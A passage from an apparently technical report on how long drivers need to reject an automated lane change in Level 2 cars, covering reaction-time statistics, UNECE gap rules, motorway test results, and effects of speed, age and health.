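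The spread can be estimated roughly from published results. Madigan and colleagues give standard errors for the times to indicate, from which the standard deviation between drivers works out at 2.2 to 2.8 seconds. If those times are log-normal, the spread is

√ln(1 + (standard deviation ÷ average)²)

or about 0.30 when drivers took over from the Level 2 system and 0.43 to 0.45 in the other two conditions. Karimi and colleagues timed how long drivers waited in the joining lane before they began to merge, and the same formula gives 0.50 to 0.53. These drivers were choosing their own moment to change lanes, which isn't the same as refusing one against a deadline. Madigan and colleagues also averaged 12 responses for each driver, which hides some of the variation. Still, 0.4 looks like a reasonable middle value, and Eriksson and Stanton's wide range suggests that the tail may be longer.

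The median of 2.2 seconds has less support. It is barely above the fastest time in Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried experiment, so using it means assuming that drivers can reject a manoeuvre much faster than they take over control when unhurried. That is plausible for a driver who is watching the road with her thumb near the button. If every driver needed one more second because her hands were in her lap, 59 per cent would miss the three-second window, and the window needed to cover 95 per cent of drivers would grow to about 5.25 seconds.

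The example also treats all drivers as one group, but the times for a mix of attentive and distracted drivers would have a longer tail than a single curve can show.

Repeated announcements make it more likely that the driver will at some point reject the manoeuvre too late. Suppose the car announces the same unwanted lane change three times because it detects that circumstances have changed, and the driver has a 22 per cent chance of being too late each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the car pulls out at least once is about 52 per cent. However, a driver who has just refused may well be quicker the second time, because she has already looked in the mirror and her thumb is still on the button.

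## How speed changes the time available

The Futurium post asks whether the veto window should be longer at higher speeds. A longer window could be justified if drivers need more time to think when they are going fast, or because the car covers more road in the same three seconds. The evidence that drivers need more time to think is weak. The distances are easy to calculate, but the car's own speed matters less than how fast the traffic behind is catching up with it.

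### Whether drivers react more slowly at speed

In *Effect of driving speed on reaction time during motorway driving* (1995), 24 people drove about 200 kilometres on a real motorway at 70, 90 and 110 km/h while responding to sounds. They reacted more slowly at 70 km/h than at 110. The Swedish report *effekt av korhastighet pa reaktionstid vid langkorning med bil*, which has the same design and probably describes the same experiment, calls the difference slight and adds that drivers felt less energetic towards the end of the journey at the lowest speed. Because the distance was always the same, the drive took nearly three hours at 70 km/h and less than two at 110, so boredom or tiredness may explain the slower reactions.

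Responding to a sound is reasonably similar to noticing a chime, but it doesn't require the driver to understand any traffic. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how drivers take in the traffic in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*. On a test rig, 15 drivers took over from an automated car at 60, 80 or 100 km/h and steered round an obstacle. The researchers used eye tracking to time how long the drivers looked around before settling on the road ahead. That time increased with speed, the opposite of the result for responding to a sound. It fell when drivers had less warning, though the researchers think the hurried drivers may have understood less of the scene.

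The researchers gave drivers the same warning times at each speed, so the faster drivers had just as long to respond. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to tension at high speed, which they don't seem to have measured separately. Fifteen drivers is also a very small sample, especially when divided into novice, average and skilled groups. The two experiments could still be consistent, because a driver could hear the chime just as quickly at 110 km/h but take longer to look around.

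Having less time before a collision can make drivers react faster. *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control* found shorter reaction times in its conditions with three or five seconds left before a collision. However, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, in which 30 people took over in 18 simulated scenarios, found that neither the time gap to the car ahead nor that car's acceleration significantly affected reaction times, which averaged 3.12 seconds. Both did affect how long the drivers took to control the car afterwards.

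*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) mentions earlier findings that speed affects the time and quality of take-overs, but doesn't include speed among its own 18 variables. An effect of speed would also be hard to detect by comparing separate studies, because their average take-over times vary so widely. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and finds no consensus on a time that suits all situations.

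There is little evidence to support a longer window at 130 km/h on the grounds that drivers think more slowly at that speed. Zhang and colleagues tested speeds only up to 100 km/h, so their result is a reason to run the experiment at motorway speeds with drivers who are supervising the automation.

### What three seconds cover

A car travels 42 metres in three seconds at 50 km/h and 108 metres at 130 km/h. This difference matters when the driver is approaching a fixed point, such as an exit. If a car travelling at 130 km/h announces a lane change three seconds before starting it and takes seven seconds to complete it, the car covers 361 metres in total, so a driver whose exit is 400 metres ahead should probably refuse the manoeuvre.

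The traffic in the next lane is moving too. If a motorcycle behind the driver is going as fast as she is, it stays the same distance away whether they are both doing 50 km/h or 130 km/h. If it is going 30 km/h faster, it gains 25 metres in three seconds, whatever her speed. So for the vehicles that most often give her reason to reject a manoeuvre, what matters is the closing speed, the difference between their speed and hers.

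### The gap behind the car

UNECE takes closing speed into account in its rule on approaching vehicles. The system must be designed so that a vehicle coming up in the target lane doesn't have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. The gap between the two must also never be less than the distance the lane-changing car travels in one second. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, write this as a formula with a reaction time of 1.4 seconds for the driver behind. It adds up three distances:

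- Until the driver behind brakes, the gap shrinks by the closing speed times the reaction time.
- While she brakes, the closing speed falls steadily to zero. This takes closing speed ÷ braking seconds, at half the original closing speed on average, so the gap shrinks by another closing speed² ÷ (2 × braking).
- What is left must be at least one second's travel for the car in front.

The gap needed when the lane change starts is therefore

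gap = closing speed × 1.4 s + closing speed² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²) + own speed × 1 s

If a car is travelling at 100 km/h and another approaches from behind at 130 km/h, the closing speed is 8.3 metres per second. The three distances are then 11.7, 11.6 and 27.8 metres, or 51 metres in all. The gap shrinks by 25 metres during a three-second veto window, so for it to be 51 metres when the window closes, it must be 76 metres when the manoeuvre is announced and the window opens.

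| Own speed | Approaching speed | Gap at the start | Gap when a 3 s window opens | Gap when a 6 s window opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 110 km/h | 33 m | 41 m | 50 m |
| 100 km/h | 130 km/h | 51 m | 76 m | 101 m |
| 130 km/h | 160 km/h | 59 m | 84 m | 109 m |
| 80 km/h | 130 km/h | 74 m | 115 m | 157 m |
| 120 km/h | 200 km/h | 147 m | 213 m | 280 m |

Making both cars 30 km/h faster adds only 8 metres to the gap, as the second and third rows show. But if the car behind travels at 130 km/h instead of 110 while the car in front stays at 100, the gap grows by 18 metres at the start of the lane change and by 35 metres at the announcement. The formula squares the closing speed, so large speed differences count for much more than small ones.

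The fourth row fits the driver behind the lorry. If the lorry is doing 80 km/h, so is she, and a car approaching from behind at 130 km/h needs more room than it would if she were doing 100. A window based only on her own speed would give her less time at 80 km/h, the more dangerous case.

The formula simplifies the rule slightly. UNECE has the system make two assumptions about when the other driver starts braking: 1.4 seconds after the first sideways movement, and 0.4 seconds after the tyre crosses the line. The 0.4 seconds becomes 1.4 if the system hasn't detected the approaching car for at least a second just before the crossing. In the earlier example of a two-second drift to the line, 0.4 seconds after the crossing is 2.4 seconds after the first movement, and applying both assumptions raises the gap from 51 to 59 metres.

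The text doesn't explain the 1.4 seconds. A September 2024 UNECE paper by the European Commission, Germany and the industry groups OICA and CLEPA covers lane changes and reaction time, so the drafters had evidently discussed it.

Mattas and colleagues classify braking above 3 metres per second squared as hard and describe it as uncommon on motorways, so braking at that limit isn't gentle. UNECE also wants systems to aim not to slow other road users unreasonably, particularly when the lane change isn't urgent, such as when overtaking a slower vehicle. If the driver behind had to brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, the gap needed for speeds of 100 and 130 km/h would grow from 51 to 74 metres. For 120 and 200 km/h, it would be 311 metres.

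### Sensor range as a limit on longer windows

The system may begin the lane change procedure only if the target lane has enough free space or enough can reasonably be expected to open up. To check this when it announces the manoeuvre, the system must be able to detect cars as far back as the distances in the table. Each extra second of warning adds 8 metres to that distance if the approaching car is 30 km/h faster, and 22 metres if it is 80 km/h faster. A six-second window on a road where people drive at 200 km/h requires sensors that reliably detect a car 280 metres behind.

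UNECE doesn't require anything like that. If the system detects no approaching car, it must assume one is just beyond the range of its rear sensors. For announced lane changes, the system assumes this car is travelling at 10 per cent above the speed limit or at 130 km/h, whichever is lower. Under the formula, a car doing 120 km/h then needs only 39 metres of clear road behind it, because the assumed car is only slightly faster.

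That assumption is inadequate on a German motorway without a speed limit. Suppose the sensors reach 100 metres and a driver is approaching at 200 km/h just outside that range. The system detects no one in the lane and starts to move. The driver brakes 1.4 seconds later and has to decelerate at nearly 7 metres per second squared to preserve the one-second gap, more than twice the rate intended under the rule. The system should detect her soon after the movement begins and may still be able to cancel, but it had not detected her when it announced the lane change.

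The driver might not have been able to veto the manoeuvre in time. When a three-second window opened, the fast car was about 167 metres behind. At that distance, a car looks slightly wider than the full moon in a flat mirror, and smaller in a convex one. Even if she sees it, she has to notice how fast its image is growing. An earlier announcement gives her more time to look, but the car is then further away and harder to judge when she starts.

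The information that the system and the driver have at the announcement also becomes outdated. In the earlier example of cars at 100 and 130 km/h, if the one behind accelerates at 1 metre per second squared after the announcement, it gains an extra 4.5 metres over three seconds. It also needs a bigger gap because it is now faster. As a result, the gap for a lane change that was just acceptable is now 19 metres too small. Over six seconds the shortfall is 49 metres, more than twice as much. The six-second window also gives another driver twice as long to move into the target lane from the far side.

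The system can keep measuring and cancel the lane change at the last moment, but it must tell the driver when it does. Longer windows could therefore produce many announcements of lane changes that are then cancelled. The driver has no radar, so if she checks the mirror at the chime and then looks ahead, she will miss any later change in the traffic behind her. The extra seconds help her most if she checks again near the end.

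If the indicator flashes throughout the window, it can be on for no more than seven seconds before the lane change manoeuvre starts, unless national traffic rules allow longer. At 130 km/h a car travels 253 metres in seven seconds.

### A time limit that shrinks with speed

One of UNECE's limits already depends on speed. In hands-off mode, the time a driver may look away before the car must give an eyes-on request falls in a straight line between 60 and 130 km/h:

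| Speed | Latest eyes-on request | Distance covered by then |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 5.0 s | 83 m |
| 80 km/h | 4.6 s | 102 m |
| 100 km/h | 4.1 s | 115 m |
| 120 km/h | 3.7 s | 124 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m |

The limit falls by 30 per cent while the speed more than doubles, so a driver at 130 km/h can travel about 50 per cent farther without looking than a driver at the lower speed. UNECE would have had to set the limit at 2.3 seconds to keep the distance at 83 metres.

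The reason for a lower limit at high speed is that trouble can develop over a longer stretch of road before the driver looks up, and the car may not help her much. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* tested two real cars in situations their steering couldn't handle. On average, the cars asked the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left the lane, which would hardly give a driver who relied on that warning time to look up.

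The veto window should not shrink with speed as the eyes-on limit does. It is the minimum time a driver should have to read the message, check the mirror and find the button, and none of these gets quicker when she is going faster. The eyes-on limit shrinks because it is the most inattention she may have, and less is safer at high speed. If Zhang and colleagues are right that looking around takes longer at speed, or if she has to watch a distant car for longer to see how fast it is approaching, she needs a longer veto window at 130 km/h than at 80.

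By the formula for missed messages, a five-second glance has a 40 per cent chance of hiding all of a three-second window, while a 3.5-second glance has a 14 per cent chance. If the 02 series keeps these glance limits for hands-off driving, where it will allow announced lane changes, drivers would be less likely to miss an entire announcement on a fast road. Outside hands-off mode, the limit is five seconds at every speed, and a car at 130 km/h travels 181 metres in that time.

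### Lane changes measured on real motorways

Two groups, both including researchers from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, have measured how much room production cars leave. Both studied how the cars affected surrounding traffic, not how drivers responded to an announcement, so their results are more useful for judging what a veto might have to prevent than how long a veto takes.

Mattas and colleagues tested six cars with advanced Level 2 systems on Interstate 24 near Nashville for a week in autumn 2024. Five of the six systems changed lanes on that road. One of these could do so without the driver's confirmation, and another could suggest a lane change for the driver to confirm. The team recorded 692 lane changes, including manual ones. In 161 of them, another of the team's cars was less than 100 metres behind in the target lane.

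Only three of the cars had enough data to analyse the gaps, and their drivers had requested all the assisted lane changes. All three cars often started a lane change with a smaller gap than Regulation No. 171 requires, and so did people driving by hand. This isn't a breach, because American cars don't have to follow that regulation, but it shows what manufacturers choose to do without the rule.

In most cases the driver behind slowed only a little or not at all. But one of the three cars once cut in so sharply that the driver behind had to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. People in the cars said at the time that the manoeuvre was unsafe, and the team decided not to repeat it. Mattas and colleagues note that the system behaves very consistently, so it probably cuts in this way for ordinary customers too, who are responsible for stopping it and may trust it too much.

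The quickest car took about five seconds to complete the lane change, and the others took seven or more. The researchers fitted curves to the cars' sideways speeds, which give a more realistic estimate of the drift than assuming constant acceleration. A tyre one metre from the far edge of the line would reach it after about 2.0 seconds in the quickest car and 3.4 seconds in the slowest. A vehicle travelling 30 km/h faster than the car would gain 17 metres on it in 2.0 seconds and 28 metres in 3.4 seconds.

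A slow start to a lane change gives the driver longer to object before the car reaches the lane line, but she may not feel the movement. On the fitted curve, the slowest car moves only about four centimetres sideways in the first second. The car that could start lane changes by itself made more long ones when it started them than when the driver asked for them. Mattas and colleagues expected this, because the developer has to leave time for the driver to realise what is happening. The movement is then in effect part of her warning, and the traffic behind keeps closing in while she notices it.

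Cellina, Kriston and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Proving Ground*, tested a European car on the A31 between Dijon and Nancy. They requested lane changes while a faster car approached from behind in the next lane. The second car carried a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The test car was approved under Regulation No. 79, whose formula is the same except that it uses a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and applies when the car crosses the line. If the test car is travelling at 100 km/h and the approaching car at 130 km/h, the required gap is 43 metres.

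The system completed 18 of 27 attempted lane changes and suppressed nine. In six of the 18 (33 per cent), the approaching car was closer than the regulation allows. After accounting for measurement error, the researchers were 99 per cent confident that three of those six broke the limit. Another three completed lane changes took place beyond the LiDAR's range, so those gaps were presumably large enough.

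In all six cases the two cars had nearly the same speed, and none of them felt dangerous to the testers. If one car is doing 110 km/h and the other 115, the formula requires 31 metres, and the one-second gap accounts for all but one of them. A car that pulls out with a 25-metre gap breaks the rule, but other drivers rarely have to brake. A driver who allowed such a lane change wouldn't have made a serious mistake.

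These tests couldn't cover high closing speeds, which are more worrying. The speed limit was 130 km/h and the test car did at least 100, so the difference was 30 km/h at most. Cellina and colleagues also tested only one car. They note that approval under Regulation No. 79 requires just one test in which the system must abort a lane change because of an approaching vehicle. That test takes place on a track, with the car going slower than 100 km/h. To find out whether a longer warning is safe on a fast motorway, an authority would need tests with much faster approaching cars, preferably not on a public road.

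### Slow manoeuvres in towns

The 01 series allows system-initiated manoeuvres only on motorways and their slip roads, but it already contains a paragraph on how systems should behave if they can start manoeuvres elsewhere. Its rules for turning at junctions, driving through roundabouts and going round parked cars so far apply to manoeuvres that the driver requests or confirms. The problem with a short window in a town is nearly the opposite of the problem on a motorway.

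At 30 km/h a car covers 25 metres in three seconds, and with firm braking of 5 metres per second squared it stops in about seven metres. A driver who doesn't reject the manoeuvre in time can often just brake. On the motorway, braking after the car has pulled out would increase the risk to the traffic behind.

But the driver also has more to check. Before a right turn in a country that drives on the right, she may have to check the traffic light, a pedestrian at the crossing and a cyclist coming up on the inside. If her car has slowed to 10 km/h and the cyclist is riding at 20 km/h, he gains about eight metres in three seconds. A cyclist eight metres behind her when she hears the chime will therefore be beside her when the car begins to turn. He is the person she is most likely to hit, even though the closing speed is a third of that in the motorway example.

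Lee and colleagues also found a delay among supervising drivers in a town, at 30 mph. These drivers braked or steered 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later, and at that speed a car travels 8 to 15 metres in that time, about the length of two or three parked cars.

UNECE also lets a connected series of movements, such as changing lanes and crossing a junction, be announced as a single manoeuvre, as long as the driver can understand the combination. The driver would then have to judge both the lane change and the junction in the same warning time, even though they can't yet see much of the junction.

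The eyes-on rules are also weaker at very low speeds. The five-second limit applies only above 10 km/h, and a car turning across a pedestrian crossing may well be moving more slowly than that. The car still must not start a manoeuvre while the driver is looking away, but it doesn't have to tell her to look up beforehand.

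## How age, experience and health change the time needed

On the road and in simulators, researchers often find little or no difference between older and younger drivers' reaction times, although laboratory results suggest that the driver behind the lorry would need longer for all four steps if she were 75. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Older Driver Perception-Reaction Time for Intersection Sight Distance and Object Detection*, an American report on road experiments from the early 1990s, laboratory studies find that almost every part of reacting slows with age, including handling information, searching a scene, starting a response and moving.

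### Ageing and the four steps

Hearing loss in old age usually affects high-pitched sounds first, so the pitch of the chime matters as well as its volume. *Limited Self-Driving Vehicle Automation* (Clark, 2016), a simulator experiment, used beeps of 350 and 400 hertz, a little above middle C on a piano. Many older people can hear beeps at that pitch even if they would miss a chime of several thousand hertz. Older eyes also need more contrast and take longer to refocus from the road to a nearby panel. None of the age experiments described here measured how many tenths of a second these changes add.

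To understand the traffic, the driver has to notice things away from the centre of her vision, such as a motorcycle in the mirror. Older people find this harder the further an object is from where they are looking, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Clark also cites research showing that people switch attention more slowly as they age, and the driver has to switch between the message, the mirror and the lorry.

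A stiff neck makes it harder to check the blind spot. The Federal Highway Administration came closest to measuring this. It used video to find out when drivers turning right at a junction last looked left for traffic, and found no effect of age. But drivers turn their necks less to look left at a junction than to look over a shoulder, and the drivers in the study could wait until they were ready.

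Age also affects the decision itself. In another of the agency's experiments, younger drivers accepted shorter gaps in traffic than older drivers did. An older driver may therefore want to refuse lane changes that a younger one would allow. If she wants to refuse twice as many and is too late for the same proportion of them, she will experience twice as many unwanted lane changes.

Older drivers are not necessarily slower at the last step, moving a hand or foot. The agency describes an earlier road study by Olson and colleagues in which the median time to move the foot from the accelerator to the brake was about 0.1 seconds shorter for older drivers than for younger ones.

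### Supervising compared with reading aloud

Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving on driver’s takeover*, compared 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 with 39 aged 60 to 81 in a simulator. After one minute of automated driving, a stationary car blocked the lane and the system asked the driver to take over, 20 seconds before the car would reach it. Each participant did this once after supervising the system and once after reading aloud from a tablet placed 45 degrees to the left. These are the average times after the request:

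| | Younger, supervising | Older, supervising | Younger, reading | Older, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road, hands and feet in position | 1.30 s | 1.37 s | 2.12 s | 2.92 s |
| First steering or pedal input | 2.60 s | 2.35 s | 3.10 s | 4.47 s |
| Indicator on | 6.58 s | 6.56 s | 7.41 s | 10.09 s |

Age made hardly any difference when the drivers had been supervising. When they had been reading, the older drivers got into position 0.8 seconds later than the younger ones, made their first input 1.4 seconds later and indicated 2.7 seconds later. Most of the extra time came after they had looked up and taken hold of the wheel, presumably while they worked out what to do. The drivers had 20 seconds available, so some of the delay may have been caution rather than slowness.

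The supervising drivers resemble Level 2 drivers more closely, which is encouraging for a short veto window. But they had supervised for only a minute, too short to become bored or sleepy. The road was also empty apart from the stationary car ahead, so they didn't have to judge traffic from behind.

The reading task, by contrast, exaggerates the problem, because a Level 2 car would have alerted the driver to look up after five seconds. An older driver who has looked away for three or four seconds would probably perform between the two conditions, but Li and colleagues didn't test that.

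### Experiments that found no difference

Clark tested 17 drivers aged 18 to 35 and 18 drivers aged 62 to 81. Each driver took back control 12 times, with a warning of either 4.5 or 7.5 seconds, and could do whatever they liked while the car drove itself. The younger drivers mostly used their phones and other devices, while the older drivers tended to chat. The older drivers took an average of 1.80 seconds to touch the wheel or a pedal and the younger drivers took 2.18, a difference that could be due to chance.

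Shipman's university press release, *Older Adults No Slower Than Young Adults at Taking Control of Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, summarises the version that Clark and Feng later published. The headline is accurate about response times, but the two groups drove differently after taking control. In the thesis, the older drivers braked nearly four times as hard on average and slowed to 51 km/h, compared with 65 km/h for the younger drivers.

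Clark also found that the older drivers responded faster when the warning was longer, in 1.50 seconds instead of 2.09, and concluded that they benefited more from the extra time. This conclusion is doubtful because both warnings seem to have used the same beeps, so a driver who touched the wheel within two seconds couldn't have known how long she had, except perhaps from how near the roadworks looked. The study had response times for only 16 older drivers, so the result may well be due to chance, and it is weak support for giving older drivers a longer veto window.

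Several other studies point the same way:

- Körber and colleagues (2016) had drivers answer questions on a hands-free phone before taking over. Li and colleagues report that age had no significant effect on the time they took. Clark adds that this held with no traffic, medium traffic and heavy traffic, and that the older drivers braked more often and stayed further from a collision.
- Molnar (2017) gave drivers no other task. According to Li and colleagues, people aged 65 to 75 behaved much like people aged 25 to 45.
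- *Exploring Transitional Automation with New and Old Drivers* (2016) compared young or new drivers, other adults and seniors in a simulator after they had watched a film, read a story or supervised the car. It found no significant differences in how they drove afterwards.
- The 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang's team found no consistent effect of age, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues report.

Li and colleagues have a plausible explanation for their different result. In the other experiments, drivers had no task or could interrupt it when they liked, so an older driver could pause her conversation and look at the road whenever she felt uneasy. Someone reading aloud with her head turned away can't do that as easily. The explanation also fits their table, where the age difference appears only after reading.

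The older volunteers were probably also healthier than average. Li and colleagues accepted only active drivers, and Clark recruited from a volunteers' club and a university's pool of research participants, then screened for motion sickness. Clark's average for older drivers also leaves out two unusually well-prepared people, who had no response times because they kept their hands and feet on the controls or acted before the warning. The Federal Highway Administration found women over 70 the hardest group to recruit for road studies. In its junction experiment, these women were slower than men of the same age but about as fast as the younger drivers.

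Older drivers also compensate by being careful, but some forms of care are less useful for a veto. Slowing down after a take-over gives a driver more time to think, whereas braking does not extend the veto window. The car may also not treat braking as a refusal of the lane change. The older drivers in Clark's and Körber's experiments relied on the brake more than the younger ones did, so they might be more likely to try to refuse a lane change by braking.

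Li and colleagues point out that many older drivers also avoid heavy traffic, bad weather and driving at night. A driver who compensates for slow reactions by staying behind lorries loses that protection if her car starts overtaking by itself. However, a report on older drivers by the German car industry association VDA finds that they fear being at the mercy of an automated system and want to be able to monitor it. A driver who distrusts the car is more likely to be watching when the chime sounds.

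### Braking for a barrel on a real road

Lerner (1993), in *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers*, tested drivers in their own cars on a real road. The drivers thought they were there to judge the quality of the road. While they were travelling at about 64 km/h, a large yellow crash barrel rolled out from behind some bushes about 61 metres ahead, or about 3.4 seconds away at that speed. Hidden chains stopped the barrel at the roadside.

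The full report from the Federal Highway Administration gives these times from the barrel's appearance to the first braking:

| Age | Drivers timed | Average | Standard deviation | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | 14 | 1.44 s | 0.48 s | 1.97 s |
| 65–69 | 18 | 1.59 s | 0.38 s | 1.92 s |
| 70 and over | 24 | 1.49 s | 0.34 s | 1.72 s |

The slowest driver took 2.54 seconds. The differences between the age groups' averages were not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation from the table, the two older groups combined were on average 0.09 seconds slower than the youngest, give or take 0.24 seconds, so the true difference could be as much as a third of a second.

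The table also covers only a minority of the participants. The researchers started with 253 and lost more than half to equipment failures, bad weather and other problems. Of the 116 who remained, about half braked, others only steered and 13 per cent did neither. Drivers who didn't brake have no braking time, so the averages leave out anyone who failed to notice the barrel.

Braking for a barrel rolling towards the road takes little thought. The Federal Highway Administration suggests that older drivers may have kept up with younger ones by braking more reflexively, while the younger drivers used their faster thinking to assess the situation first. Reflexes are less useful for rejecting an automated manoeuvre. The agency also warns that age could matter more in events more complex or ambiguous than emergency braking.

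Its own experiment on lane changes supports that warning. Drivers passed 13 places where they might have to change lanes, such as the end of a motorway lane. The researchers timed how long drivers took to recognise this after the first sign or marking they used became visible. Older drivers generally took longer.

American road designers at the time allowed 2.5 seconds for a driver to react to an emergency, but between 5.7 and 10 seconds to recognise and decide on an unexpected manoeuvre of this kind. At least 85 per cent of each age group needed well under the longer allowance, though not necessarily less than three seconds. Judging an announced lane change is more like making that kind of decision than braking for a barrel, although the driver has the advantage of being told which manoeuvre to consider.

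### New drivers and first-time users

The 2016 comparison of new and old drivers is the only experiment here with a group of new drivers, but it grouped them with young drivers, so it can't show how a 45-year-old with a new licence compares with a 19-year-old who has been driving for two years. It also measured how people drove after a take-over, not how well they decided whether to refuse a manoeuvre. A new driver has had less practice at judging closing speeds in a mirror, so may well need longer to understand the traffic, even if they can press a button just as quickly.

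Younger drivers' inexperience may also hide some of the effect of ageing. The younger group in Clark's experiment was 19.9 years old on average, so most of them can't have been driving for long. In Li and colleagues' study, 15 of the 37 younger drivers drove less than 3,000 miles a year, compared with six of the 39 older ones. If older drivers are slower because of their age but quicker because of their experience, the two effects can partly cancel out. The gap might be bigger if older drivers were compared with experienced 40-year-olds.

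A driver can also have decades of experience and be new to the system. The take-over experiments give little idea of how such a driver would perform, because the participants learned what the signals meant before anyone timed them. Clark's drivers did a practice drive that they could repeat, and Li and colleagues' drivers practised until they said they were comfortable. Even the professional assessors studied by Bazilinskyy and colleagues trained for an average of 11.5 minutes.

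A driver who hires a car may get no training. When the chime sounds, she first has to work out what it means, and she may not know that the car will carry out the manoeuvre if she does nothing. None of these experiments timed an untrained driver's response to a first warning.

Drivers don't always get faster with repeated take-overs. Neither age group in Clark's experiment improved over 12 take-overs, perhaps because the experiment was so short, although Clark had expected them to. In the on-road studies, by contrast, drivers responded faster over several rides. In ordinary use, a driver learns where the button is, but she may also pay less attention as she gets used to a reliable system.

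### Fatigue, medication and disability

The barrel experiment provides an indirect test of tiredness. Some participants had been driving for more than an hour when the barrel appeared and others for about ten minutes, but the two groups braked equally quickly. However, the groups followed different procedures, and an hour of daytime driving is not very tiring for most people.

Supervising an automated car can itself make drivers sleepy. Clark describes a simulator study by Miller and colleagues (2015) in which reading or watching a film kept people more alert than supervising did. This is a problem for Level 2 automation, where drivers must supervise the car and may not read or watch films. The study doesn't show how many seconds to add to the veto window for a sleepy driver.

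There is even less evidence about medication. None of the take-over experiments described here compared people taking a sedating medicine with people who were not. Clark quotes an earlier finding that medical conditions, medications and impairments put older drivers at greater risk of a crash, but crashes have many causes besides slow responses.

None of these studies included drivers with severe hearing loss either. Under UNECE's proposal, the second signal can be just a chime. A deaf driver would not hear it and would have to see the message, so the earlier calculation for glances without a chime applies to her whenever she looks away. A vibrating seat would help her more than an extra second of warning.

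For a driver with limited movement, the delay depends on which movement is difficult and which control the car uses. Leg pain can slow her move to the brake without affecting how quickly she presses a button under her thumb, while arthritis in her hands can slow the button press but not the braking. Someone who steers with one hand on a knob may be unable to reach a button on the other side of the wheel without letting go. More time won't help a driver who can't turn her neck far enough to see the blind spot, though an extra mirror or a camera image might. These are reasonable expectations, but the experiments described here didn't measure any of them.

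### Differences within an age group

In the barrel experiment, four of the 14 drivers aged 20 to 40 took at least 1.93 seconds to brake, while 20 of the 24 aged 70 and over took less than 1.75 seconds. The averages for the three age groups were within 0.15 seconds of each other, and the standard deviation within each group was at least twice that.

Older drivers can also differ more among themselves, so an average for the group describes many of them badly. Li and colleagues report that the time to the first steering or pedal input had a standard deviation of 1.71 seconds among older drivers and 0.86 seconds among younger ones. Some of this spread comes from combining the two tasks, and removing the difference between the tasks leaves roughly 1.3 and 0.8 seconds.

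To see what this means for a window set by age, suppose the median time to refuse is 2.2 seconds for younger drivers and 2.5 for older ones (both figures are invented), with the same log-normal spread of 0.4 as in the earlier example. A randomly chosen older driver would then refuse faster than a randomly chosen younger one about 41 per cent of the time.

With a three-second window, 22 per cent of the younger drivers and 32 per cent of the older ones are too late. Clark gives the share of older drivers in the United States as 17 per cent. Among 100 drivers, then, about 18 younger and between five and six older ones miss the window:

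| Veto window | Younger drivers too late | Older drivers too late | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s for everyone | 18 | 5.5 | 24 |
| 4 s for older drivers only | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 s for everyone | 5.6 | 2 | 8 |

Giving older drivers an extra second helps them considerably, but it does not help most of the drivers who respond too late, because most of those drivers are younger. If older drivers vary more, with a spread of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the window needed for 95 per cent of them to respond in time grows from 4.8 to 5.7 seconds, though many older drivers would still manage with three.

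A driver's activity at the time can matter more than her age. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, older drivers took 2.1 seconds longer to make their first input after reading than after supervising. After supervising, they were on average slightly faster than drivers 45 years younger.

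## Alternatives: longer windows, adaptive windows and asking for confirmation

A manufacturer can help drivers who need more than three seconds in four ways. It can give everyone a longer veto window, or have the car predict how long each driver needs. It can also make the car ask for permission, or make it wait until the driver has looked at the lane it is about to enter. The four designs don't all treat a driver's silence in the same way:

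| Design | When the car may overtake the lorry | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Longer window | After a fixed time, such as six seconds | The car overtakes |
| Adaptive window | After the time the system predicts she needs | The car overtakes |
| Confirmation | Once she agrees | The car stays in its lane |
| Gaze condition | Once she has looked in the mirror and had time to object | The car stays in its lane |

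### A longer window for everyone

A longer fixed window is the simplest change, but each extra second helps fewer drivers than the one before. In the earlier worked example, where the median driver needs 2.2 seconds to refuse, a three-second window is too short for 22 drivers out of 100, a four-second window for seven, a five-second window for two and a six-second window for fewer than one. Yet each extra second still gives faster traffic behind another second to close in, so the sensors have to reach further back each time.

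A longer window needn't hold the driver up behind the lorry. If her car is doing 100 km/h and the lorry 80, the gap closes by 5.6 metres every second, so the system can add three seconds to the window by announcing the lane change when the car is 17 metres further back. But it will then have to cancel more of the lane changes it has announced. A driver who has heard several chimes for lane changes that never happened will probably take longer to look up at the next one, which uses up some of the extra time.

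A manufacturer could give its driver six seconds to reject a lane change, without showing the traffic behind a longer indication, by sounding the chime three seconds before the indicator comes on. *Intelligent transport systems*, a draft standard for Level 3 lane changes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), doesn't allow any tyre to touch the lane marking until three seconds after the indicator comes on. Nobody has to veto a lane change at Level 3, so those three seconds are presumably for other road users.

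In the ISO draft, the system searches for a gap before it notifies the driver and switches on the indicator. A Level 2 system could provide the extra time by telling the driver when it starts searching, so that she could look for herself during the search.

### Predicting how long a driver needs

An adaptive window would give most drivers three seconds and the slower ones more. Mostafavi and colleagues propose a way to predict the time a driver needs after a take-over request. The system keeps a record of past take-overs. Each entry includes the driver's age, gender, personality and trust in automation, what she had been doing and for how long, the traffic, and the reason for the request. When a new request is due, the system goes through four steps:

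1. It compares the new situation with the stored ones and keeps those that are similar enough. If there are none, it allows four seconds.
2. Among the similar cases, it picks the one in which the driver took over best, and allows the same time.
3. If the new driver then takes over badly, it corrects the stored time by the difference between how long she took and how long the earlier driver took.
4. It adds the new case to the record.

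The first step needs a measure of how different two situations are:

difference = sum of (weight × difference on each factor) ÷ sum of weights

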